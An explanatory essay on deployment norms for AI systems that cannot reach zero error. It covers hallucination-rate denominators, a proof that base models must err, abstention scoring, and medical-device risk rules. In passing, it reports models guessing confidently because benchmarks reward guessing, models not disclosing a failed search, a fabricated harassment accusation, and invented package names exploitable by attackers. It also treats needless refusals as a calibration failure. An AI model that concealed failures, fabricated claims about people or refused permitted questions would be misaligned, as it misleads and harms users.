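# Deployment norms for AI systems whose error rate cannot be driven to zero

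## Releasing a system that is known to make mistakes

Deployment norms are the rules that determine whether an AI system may be released, what users must be told about its faults, and which tasks it must not be used for. Some are laws, and many are only company policy. Most of these systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are built on large language models. These models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. People ask the systems about tax, symptoms, case law and polling hours. In a Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults reported using AI chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they search for information with them (cited in McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

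Companies that release AI systems know that some of the answers users get will be false. In *Introducing GPT-5.2*, the launch page for one model, OpenAI called the model imperfect, "like all models", and advised users to double-check anything critical. Newer models do better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document in which OpenAI published the model's test results, reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor. But there are mathematical reasons to expect that some errors will always remain.

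### Errors, harms and the people responsible

A factual error is any false statement by the system, whatever the cause. A hallucination is a factual error that is plausible and presented as known fact. Many researchers use "hallucination" more loosely. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) also includes flattery, oversimplification and false impressions of consensus in its taxonomy. The broader usage has some merit, since an answer can mislead without containing a false statement. But measuring an error rate requires counting errors, and false statements are easier to count than flattery.

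An AI system can get a fact slightly wrong without inventing it. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts blindly reviewed 100 of the 14,274 claims that an automated checker had accepted and found 5 factual errors, none of them fabrications. Two gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another raised a recommendation from Class IIa to Class I, the strongest grade.

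A system can also abstain from answering, for instance by saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts responses to questions with a single right answer into accurate ones, errors and abstentions, and ranks errors as worse than abstentions.

Severity is how bad the harm is if someone relies on an error. The EU's AI Act (*Article 3*, European Commission) defines risk as the combination of severity and probability. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A 1-in-100 chance of losing €10 and a 1-in-a-million chance of losing €100,000 both give an expected loss of ten cents per answer. Most people wouldn't treat those two risks alike, which is a reason to consider probability and severity separately as well as their product.

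Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the chosen safety measures are in place. In the cardiology test, the safety measure was an automated checker. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of the claims the checker had accepted were wrong, or about 452 claims, with a wide margin (95 to 963). This figure measures residual error. Estimating residual risk would also require knowing what each mistake could do to a patient whose doctor relied on it.

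In the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and makes it available. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. If a hospital adds a chatbot from OpenAI to its website, OpenAI is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

### One false date, counted three ways

An error rate is a share of something, and the figure means little until one knows of what. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the Moon and gets this paragraph:

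The Moon orbits the Earth at an average distance of about 384,000 kilometres. It completes an orbit in about 27 days. Its diameter is about 3,470 kilometres. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on it in July 1969. The last astronauts to walk there left in December 1974.

The last date should be 1972. Suppose that ten people asked the chatbot five questions each that day, that every answer contained five claims, and that the date was the only mistake. Then the chatbot got 1 claim in 250 wrong (0.4%), got 1 answer in 50 wrong (2%), and misinformed 1 user in 10 (10%). All three rates are correct, so a company would be tempted to publish the lowest and a critic the highest.

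If each claim independently has a probability *p* of being false, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one falsehood with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which grows quickly with length. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) measured hallucination rates per claim and per answer for eight systems that look up passages of law before they answer. On the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the system with the lowest claim-level rate hallucinated in 1.5% of its claims. Its answers had about 18 claims each, and 20.1% of the answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. The formula predicts about 24%, so the errors cluster a little, and half of the 30 faulty answers had more than one.

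The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Das and colleagues counted a claim as hallucinated if the legal text didn't support it, even if the text didn't contradict it. When they counted only contradicted claims, the same system's rate was 0.9% of claims and 10.7% of answers. The narrower count deserves some caution, because on a French-language civil code it was higher for this system than the broader count (16.6% of answers against 8.3%), which shouldn't happen if contradicted claims are a subset of unsupported ones. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that 12.7% of claims by its model o3 were incorrect. At roughly nine claims per response, about 70% of responses would contain at least one error if errors were independent. OpenAI reported 22.0%, partly because it counted only responses with a *major* error.

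OpenAI has since changed which errors it counts. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) still reported the share of responses with at least one major error, but *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports the share with any factual error, so the two series aren't directly comparable. The size of an improvement also depends on whether errors are measured per claim or per response. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, that model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's on one set of prompts, while its full responses to the same prompts were 18% less likely to contain an error.

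*MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants that must remember a patient's history, probably uses the oddest denominator. It defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of *incorrect* responses in which the model answered confidently rather than refusing. A system that got 990 of 1,000 questions right and gave confident wrong answers to the other ten would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

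A measured error rate also depends on the choice of questions. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports research in which major models failed on 57% of financial questions. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with web browsing in five domains, including finance and tax. The two figures do not contradict each other, because they come from different models, questions and definitions of failure. A customer could not use either to predict how often a chatbot will be wrong about a pension.

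### A million questions a day

Real figures are hard to compare, so a hypothetical case is useful. A service answers 1 million questions a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 20,000 errors. If 1% of those errors lead to serious harm, such as an untreated illness or a ruinous legal mistake, there are 200 serious harms a day.

Over a year, the same service causes 73,000 harms and exposes a person with one question to a 1 in 5,000 chance of serious harm. People who disagree about releasing it may be thinking of different figures. If errors fell at random, someone who asks five questions a day would have about a 30% chance of at least one serious harm within a year. That looks too high for today's general-purpose chatbots, so the 1% is best read as a round number, not an estimate.

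Measurements of that second percentage are rare, but a study of seven chatbots before the 2026 midterm elections comes close. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives the figures that NPR reported: 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of answers contained an error that could mislead a voter, such as by causing them to miss a deadline. Roughly two in five of the wrong answers could therefore have done damage. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. The figures don't show how many people lost a vote, which depends on whether they checked the answers.

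AI output is harder to check than the output of most technologies. In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, Cook points out that even wrong answers are plausible because of how the models are built. A model asked for the capital of Illinois might wrongly give Chicago, but it wouldn't give Seattle. He suggests weighing the cost of an error against the cost of validating the output. A bad picture does little harm and is easy to spot. The difficult cases are those where both costs are high.

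The two percentages are also linked. Li and colleagues argue that users can come to trust a more accurate system blindly and stop checking it. If the service halved its error rate to 1%, but users checked so much less that 2% of the remaining errors did serious harm, there would still be 200 harms a day. This is an argument, not a measurement, but it means a falling error rate does not by itself prove that fewer people get hurt.

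### Thresholds, disclosure duties and domain restrictions

Rules for releasing a fallible system mostly take one of three forms. A threshold is a stated level of error or risk above which nobody may use the system for a given purpose. In the example, it applies to the 2% error rate. A disclosure duty requires a company to tell users or authorities about the system's errors or limits. It mainly affects the 1% of errors that cause serious harm, because a user who knows the limits may check an answer before acting on it. A domain restriction bars the system from a field or allows it there only on conditions. If medical questions made up 5% of the traffic and caused half of the serious harm, refusing them would prevent 100 harms a day but would also withhold 50,000 answers, most of them presumably right. The people refused would then ask someone else or not ask anyone.

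Legislators can impose all of these. The EU published its AI Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026; it applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. Since 2 August 2026, the act has required companies to disclose that a person is dealing with an AI system, but this disclosure does not tell people how often the system is wrong. The act also restricts domains by requiring risk management and human oversight for systems in eight listed "high-risk" categories. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the compliance date for these systems to 2 December 2027.

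Standards bodies write technical documents on how to measure error or manage risk, but these aren't binding until a law or contract refers to them. Courts act after someone has relied on a false answer and seeks compensation. Li and colleagues mention a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told that he could apply for a discount after flying. The decision in such a dispute also gives other airlines an idea of what to expect. Professions regulate their own members, so a bar association can discipline a lawyer who files an invented citation but not the company whose software invented it.

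Companies make rules through terms of use and product design. OpenAI instructs GPT-6 Astra to stop for the user's approval before certain purchases and messages, and trains it to refuse more often when a user looks high-risk. A company can put these rules into effect on the day of release, long before a statute could take effect, and can withdraw them as quickly.

### The case for not releasing it at all

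The simplest norm would be to ban the release of any system known to produce falsehoods, and there are serious arguments for it. The provider in the example knows tonight that about 20,000 of tomorrow's answers will be false, but neither it nor the people asking know which ones. A person who made that many assertions, knowing that some were false but not which, would seem reckless. The 200 people who come to serious harm also never agreed to bear it for everyone else's convenience.

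Societies do not apply this rule to other things they rely on. Regulators approve medicines knowing that some patients will suffer serious side effects. Penicillin can kill patients who are allergic to it, but doctors prescribe it because untreated infections also kill. The decision depends on how patients would fare without the drug. Withdrawing the answering service would prevent 200 serious harms a day, but it would also remove 980,000 correct answers, and the people who wanted them would turn to a search engine, a friend or guesswork. If those alternatives seriously harm more than 200 people a day, the ban does net harm, which a rule based only on falsehoods does not take into account.

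A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain expects a dry day three times in ten, but a farmer is still better off with the forecast than without it. Much of the benefit comes from the stated probability, which the farmer can use to decide how much to risk. The case for release is therefore stronger for an AI system that reports its uncertainty than for one that presents every answer with the same confidence.

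Human professionals also make mistakes. The law generally requires doctors and lawyers to take reasonable care, not to be infallible. They must also be trained and licensed, and they can be held liable if they are careless. A ban on every known source of falsehoods would shut down hospitals, newspapers and libraries.

The comparison with medicine has a weakness, because a patient who takes a drug usually gets the benefit along with the risk and has consented to both. Li and colleagues describe an American law professor whom ChatGPT included in a list of legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone, citing a *Washington Post* report that did not exist. The professor had neither agreed to the risk nor shared in the benefit, and useful answers to other people don't obviously justify the harm to him. A defender of the ban could therefore object only to serious harm to people who never agreed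 to the risk. Even that would be stricter than the rules for cars, which kill pedestrians every day. That objection is a better argument for compensating such people than for keeping the system off the market.

The ban does correctly place the burden of justification on the provider. A drug company has to show that its product works before selling it, and a doctor has to qualify before treating anyone. The public doesn't have to prove harm first in either case. The same should hold for a provider of AI answers, which chose to release the system, earns money from it, and has logs and test results that outsiders lack. The provider should therefore state the system's error rate and its denominator, how bad the errors can be, and what people would otherwise use.

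OpenAI's August 2026 system card reports errors per claim and per response, and includes a separate set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. On these, GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than an earlier model's. But the company chose the prompts for their difficulty and warns that the results do not reflect everyday use, so an outsider cannot substitute them for the 2% in the example, let alone the 1%. A hospital that deploys the model for its own patients would have to determine both numbers itself, and would thereby take on part of the burden.

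## Why the error rate cannot reach zero

Companies train language models in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to imitate an enormous body of text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. In September 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech published a proof that well-trained base models must make errors.

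Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would make errors even if its training text contained no false statements. In practice, the internet text used for training contains many falsehoods, and models also repeat some of them.

### Writing and judging

The proof compares writing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. Writing is at least as hard, because a model that writes only true statements has in effect judged every candidate. So if some facts are hard to judge, a model will also get them wrong when it writes.

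To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues split all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. They then imagine a true-or-false test. Half of its items come from the training text, so they are valid, and half are random picks from *E*. A base model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, the model's verdict counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The result is:

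error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is the probability that a statement the base model writes is false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of test items it gets wrong. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is usually tiny because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For example, a birthday has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, *δ*, measures calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *δ* is the gap between how often the model writes statements above the cut-off and how often such statements occur in the training text.

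The factor of 2 arises in each of the two ways to fail the test. The first is to misjudge a false statement as valid. Such a statement makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much. The second is to misjudge a true statement as false because its probability falls below the cut-off. Suppose such statements make up 10% of the training text, and so 5% of the test. If *δ* is zero, the model also writes below-cut-off statements 10% of the time. Each true one has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they fill at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the output, and the rest of that 10% must be false.

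No pattern links people's names to their birthdays, so when the training text never mentions a person, the model can only guess on the test and gets half of the answers wrong. With *δ* at zero, the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. A randomly chosen date is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

A model with a large *δ* could avoid the bound, but pretraining that has gone well leaves *δ* small. The standard training objective gives better scores to models that assign high probability to real text. If a model wrote above-cut-off statements too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would improve its score. Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4, whose base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after post-training.

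### Facts that appear once

An estimate that Alan Turing devised puts a number on the bound for arbitrary facts like birthdays. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in a training text estimates how much the text has left out. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect a base model to err on at least 20% of such facts.

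The model can memorise a birthday it has seen once. Its errors fall mainly on birthdays it has never seen, and the number seen once serves only to estimate how many of those there are.

The full theorem, which holds with at least 99% probability, subtracts three corrections from the 20%. The first is 2/|*E*| (2 because "I don't know" also counts as a valid reply), the second is *δ*, and the third is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the third correction is nearly 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8%. With a billion, the correction is half a point and the guaranteed minimum is about 19%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that errs no more than about 20% of the time, so 20% is close to the true minimum for such models. They assume that people ask about facts in the same proportions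 as the training text mentions them, but they call this assumption unrealistic and expect higher error rates where it fails.

*Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, whose lower bound on the error rate becomes vacuous when the training text is very large. With an extra assumption about the regularity of the facts, a calibrated model's error rate stays close to the probability of meeting an unseen fact, however large the text. More text then helps only by leaving fewer facts unseen.

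There is some evidence from code that larger models improve less on arbitrary facts than on patterns they can learn. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 openly downloadable models on 270 programming requests, most of them impossible to fulfil. When a request broke a mathematical theorem or contained a contradiction, small models (up to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) produced baseless code 84% of the time, and large models (80 billion or more) did so 32% of the time. When a request named software packages or features that do not exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. A theorem is a pattern that a bigger model can learn, while the list of real package names is about as arbitrary as a list of birthdays. The largest model invented code for all 22 of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. An attacker who registers such a name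 can get malicious code onto the computer of anyone who follows the model's advice. The best closed models may do better. A program that looks up each package name in the official registry would catch invented packages at any model size.

Some errors have nothing to do with missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found one. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error to a poor model, a problem engineers can fix.

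### A system that never errs

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that would be easy to build and would make no errors. It has a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers the questions these cover, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

The theorem still applies to this system, but the system imitates human text so badly that its *δ* is large, and the theorem therefore does not force it to make errors. The proof rules out a model that imitates text well and never errs. A company selling an assistant does not need a perfect imitation of text, and post-training already moves its models away from one.

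The database can go out of date, which the gold example doesn't show because the symbol for gold will not change. Polling hours do change, so a database that was perfect in the spring can give wrong answers in November. Someone has to maintain it, or it has to abstain on anything that could have changed.

### Arguments that claim more

Other researchers have argued that no system of this kind, post-trained or not, can avoid error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) summarises the best-known attempt, by Ziwei Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), which uses diagonalisation, a standard technique from the theory of computation. They list every model at every stage of its training and give each entry its own question. They then define the true answer to each question as something other than what that entry replies, so every entry is wrong at least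 once. A longer version of the construction makes each one wrong infinitely often.

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, accepts the theorems but disputes their relevance. Their construction needs infinitely many possible questions, whereas real questions have a limited length, so in principle a training set could contain all of them. It also allows only one correct answer per question, so "I don't know" counts as an error. Xu cites Suzuki and colleagues, who proved that good enough data and algorithms can make the probability of error arbitrarily small, even if some errors remain possible. Separately from Xu's objections, the theorems give no error rate, so a model could satisfy them while being wrong only on questions that nobody asks.

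His own argument starts from the fact that the future need not resemble the past. He separates false memorisation, where a model contradicts something in its training data, from false generalisation, where it extends a pattern to a case the pattern does not fit. Developers can correct false memorisation because the training data are finite, but false generalisation is unavoidable in an open-ended world. Bertrand Russell's turkey makes this second kind of mistake when it concludes from daily feeding that it will always be fed. Adding a second model to check the answers does not remove the problem, because the checker has to generalise too.

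Xu does not deny that a system could avoid false generalisation by abstaining on everything new, but he replies that nobody wants such a system. A system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2. This is a good reply, but it changes the claim from what is possible to what is useful.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study an algorithm that sees a series of examples from an unknown language and must produce a new valid string at every step. For every rate *β* above zero, they construct a collection of languages for which an algorithm can limit its errors to a fraction *β* of its steps, but no lower. They also combine this minimum error rate with an upper limit on breadth, the share of the language that the algorithm ever produces. In those collections, tolerating more errors does not allow more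 breadth.

So the minimum error rate can depend on the subject matter, which seems true of chatbots as well. But the result does not transfer directly to them, because the algorithm cannot abstain and the collections are uncountable, meaning too large to put in a list. For any collection that can be listed, Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed earlier that an algorithm can stop making errors after a finite time, though that time may be very long.

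### When a guess pays

AI assistants often guess even when they could abstain. Asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so training a model to do well on such tests trains it to guess.

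Their remedy is a confidence target, *t*, stated in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The expected score from answering is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the target. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. A model that is 80% sure of a drug dose should answer under the first two targets, where its expected scores are 0.6 and 0.2, and abstain under the third, where it would lose one point on average by answering.

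The formula can also be used in reverse, to set the confidence target from the harm an error does. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much damage as a right answer does good, the target should be *c*/(1 + *c*), so a ratio of 99 calls for 99% confidence. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm in a general test, because harm varies with the application and the users. A hospital or tax office that deploys a model for one purpose is in a better position to try.

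The weak point is scoring "I don't know" as zero, which implies that not answering is harmless. That is reasonable when the question is about a birthday, but less so when someone asks whether chest pain is an emergency and has nobody else to ask.

### How often current models abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating, Cameron and Hill-Smith, introduced a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0 when the test launched. By autumn 2026 the best score was 54, even though the company had removed the questions that had become too easy.

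Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, gives enough figures to work out how two of the leading models reached their scores without using search. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly. The last three columns show both models' scores under different penalties for a wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 9 |
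|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | −130 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon makes about a fifth as many errors. Fable is the better model until the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point. The last column is somewhat unfair to Fable, since nobody told the models about the penalty of 9, and a model might abstain more if told.

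Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. Artificial Analysis leaves correct answers out of the denominator, as *MedMemoryBench* does, so the figure does not measure how often a user gets a false answer. Argon's net score is below the top three, so it can have answered at most about half of the questions correctly and must have left roughly the other half without a full answer.

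Developers can also make a model abstain less often. Anthropic reports that, on factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and has a slightly lower net score.

A model that can search the web no longer has to rely on memory, and OpenAI's error rate of under 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking was measured with web browsing. OpenAI measured the improvement it reported from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra was also less likely to repeat the flagged error. These conversations are unusually error-prone by design, so the results are weak evidence about everyday error rates.

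Search can also fail, and then the model must either guess or admit that the search failed. OpenAI tested this by giving models tasks that required a search tool but making the tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention the problem. As Kalai and colleagues note, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

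### What "irreducible" can mean

The hypothetical service described earlier answers a million questions a day and gets 20,000 wrong. If its provider set a higher confidence target, so that the service abstained on 10% of questions and erred on 0.5% of the rest, it would give 900,000 answers, 4,500 of them wrong, and leave 100,000 questions unanswered. If 1% of errors still led to serious harm, there would be 45 serious harms a day instead of 200.

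If the service answers the remaining questions as it did before, the 100,000 answers it withholds would have included 15,500 wrong ones and 84,500 right ones. The provider gives up about five and a half right answers for each error it prevents, which is worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for film trivia.

If the service could detect which of its answers were wrong, it would abstain on only 20,000 questions, answer the other 98% and make no errors. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that confident falsehoods and inappropriate refusals are both failures of calibration. On this view, the 4,500 errors and the 84,500 needless abstentions have a common cause, and a developer can reduce both by making the model's confidence better match its accuracy.

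How far a system can reduce its errors by abstaining depends on the kind of question. For birthdays and package names, it can in principle check whether it has a record and abstain if it doesn't. People most want help with questions that require extending a pattern to a new case, such as how a new tax rule applies to an unusual business. For those questions there may be no record to check, and a confident answer can turn out wrong.

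An error rate is irreducible only at a given level of coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. A provider can reach zero errors by having the system answer nothing, and can usually lower its error rate by having it answer fewer questions. A provider that calls its 2% error rate unavoidable has already chosen a level of coverage and a confidence threshold for answering.

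## How medical devices are approved despite known errors

Makers of medical devices also choose how much error to leave in a product. Unlike most chatbot providers, they have to record and justify that choice, and for all but the simplest devices, a regulator or outside body reviews it before sale. Most follow ISO 14971, a voluntary risk management standard that the International Organization for Standardization first published in 1998 and last revised in 2019.

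### From hazard to residual risk

The manufacturer first states the device's intended use, meaning its purpose, users and setting. A home glucose meter, for instance, is for people with diabetes, who use its readings to adjust their food or insulin. The manufacturer then lists what could go wrong. For example, a user whose true level is 60 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) needs sugar soon, but if the meter shows 120, she may do nothing and pass out.

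ISO 14971 splits the probability of harm into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then hurts someone. For the hypothetical answering service, these are the 2% error rate and the 1% of errors that do serious harm. The manufacturer compares each estimate with limits it set beforehand. The standard contains no numerical limits, so two companies can comply with it fully and accept different risks.

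If a risk exceeds the limit, the manufacturer has to reduce it, and ISO 14971 ranks the ways to do so. Changing the design comes first, such as by removing a setting that users select by mistake. Safeguards come next, such as an alarm, or a meter that shows no reading when the drop of blood is too small (a form of abstention). Warnings and training come last, because they work only if people follow them. By this ranking, OpenAI's advice to double-check anything critical is the weakest kind of control.

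The manufacturer then estimates each risk again and checks whether the controls have created new ones, such as an alarm that sounds so often that people ignore it. If a residual risk is still too high and no further control is practical, the manufacturer can argue that the medical benefit outweighs it. If that argument fails, the manufacturer has to change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon the device. It also has to judge all the residual risks together, since many small risks can add up to a large one.

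The manufacturer must tell users about the significant risks that remain. After launch, it keeps collecting complaints and other information, and it returns to the risk analysis when it discovers a new hazard.

This scheme is hard to apply to software, because nobody can look up a new program's failure rate as they can a valve's. A companion standard, IEC 62304, therefore classifies medical software mainly by the worst injury it could contribute to, after accounting for safeguards outside the software. A dosing program can fall into a lower class if something else reliably catches its mistakes.

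### Two legal tests

American law requires reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective, but a device can meet this standard and still fail some of its users. Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations, a device is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as directed. It is effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for.

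The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also weighs risks against benefits, but it adds a duty to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk ratio. Suppose a device prevents 1,000 serious injuries a year and causes 50, and a redesign would cut the 50 to 20 at no loss of benefit. The original passes a plain weighing, while the EU duty requires the redesign. (A rule of "as low as reasonably practicable" would also let the manufacturer plead cost.)

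The obvious way to reduce a chatbot's wrong answers is to make it abstain more often, but it would then also withhold some right answers. If the chatbot were a medical device, the EU duty to reduce risk would require this change only if the wrong answers did enough harm to justify losing those right ones.

The FDA does not directly weigh benefit against risk for most AI medical devices in the US. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most are moderate-risk products that reached the market through a procedure known as 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA compares the new device with the older one, so it is likely to tolerate any error that it tolerated in the older one.

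### How wrong a glucose meter may be

Standards bodies and regulators do set numerical accuracy thresholds for some products. ISO 15197, the international standard for home glucose meters, includes one. The FDA sets its own in one guidance for meters that people buy over the counter and another, *Blood Glucose Monitoring Test Systems for Prescription Point-of-Care Use* (2020), for those that professionals use at the bedside. All three documents define accuracy by comparison with a more accurate laboratory method.

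| Standard | At least 95% of readings must fall within | Accepted at a true 60 mg/dL | Accepted at a true 200 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 15197 (2013) | 15 mg/dL below 100, or 15% from 100 up | 45–75 | 170–230 |
| FDA, home use (2020) | 15% | 51–69 | 170–230 |
| FDA, professional use (2020) | 12 mg/dL below 75, or 12% from 75 up | 48–72 | 176–224 |

A person who measures four times a day takes 1,460 readings a year. A meter that barely met the FDA's home threshold would put 73 of them outside the 15% margin. The FDA also asks for 99% of readings to be within 20%, which would allow about 15 readings a year to be off by more than 20%.

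A percentage alone doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. ISO 15197 therefore also requires 99% of readings to fall in the two safest zones of an error grid, a chart that plots the meter's reading against the true value. The zones, based on doctors' judgements about treatment, run from A (no effect on what the patient does) to E (dangerous). If the true level is 260 mg/dL and the meter shows 320, the reading is in zone A, because the patient's sugar is high either way. If the true level is 60 and the meter shows 120, the error is also 60 mg/dL, but the reading is in zone C, because the patient needs urgent treatment and the meter doesn't show it.

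Chatbot answers have no grid as simple as the one for glucose readings, but the same idea applies. In the test on cardiology guidelines, an evaluator could have graded the wrong heart-rate threshold by whether it would change anyone's treatment. Someone would have to make that judgement for each kind of error, whereas doctors had to draw the glucose grid only once.

The thresholds also hold only for the patients and settings in which the manufacturer tested the meter. In 2014, AACC, an association of clinical chemists, noted that hospitals were using meters on critically ill patients although the FDA had not cleared them for that purpose. The FDA proposed separate criteria for hospitals. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that the agency advised against using ISO 15197 there because it did not protect patients adequately. *Glucose meters*, an article in the laboratory magazine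 MLO, describes a period when the FDA had cleared only one meter for professional bedside use, and that clearance did not cover capillary samples, such as fingertip blood, from critically ill patients. Some specialists called for a moratorium on unapproved use after serious incidents in at least two New York hospitals.

An FDA document on glucose meters in intensive care cites the agency's 2009 warning of potentially fatal errors with one type of test strip. These strips reacted to some other sugars, such as maltose, as if they were glucose. A patient receiving a treatment that contained or produced those sugars could get a falsely high reading and then too much insulin. The strips could be accurate enough in nearly everyone else, so an overall accuracy threshold would not have protected these patients. Protecting them required a domain restriction that ruled out using the strips on anyone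 receiving such a treatment.

### A pass mark fixed before the trial

Unlike a glucose meter, which gives a number to someone who then decides what to do, IDx-DR makes the diagnosis itself. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to rescreen in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

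Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at primary care clinics. They compared the device's results with those of a Wisconsin centre that specialises in grading photographs of the retina. Before the trial, they set targets of more than 85% for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the device flags) and more than 82.5% for specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). They needed both targets because a device that flagged everyone would have perfect sensitivity.

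Abràmoff and colleagues report that the device reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. They also report that the device obtained a usable image from 96.1% of patients. This is its coverage, which should be reported alongside sensitivity and specificity.

If 100 of every 1,000 patients screened had the disease, these rates would mean 13 missed cases and 84 healthy people referred to a specialist. About half of all referrals would be unnecessary. The FDA still authorised the device in 2018, and the severity of the two errors helps to explain why. A needless referral leads to an unnecessary appointment, and a patient whose disease is missed should have another test a year later. The same miss rate would be much harder to accept in a device used to detect heart attacks.

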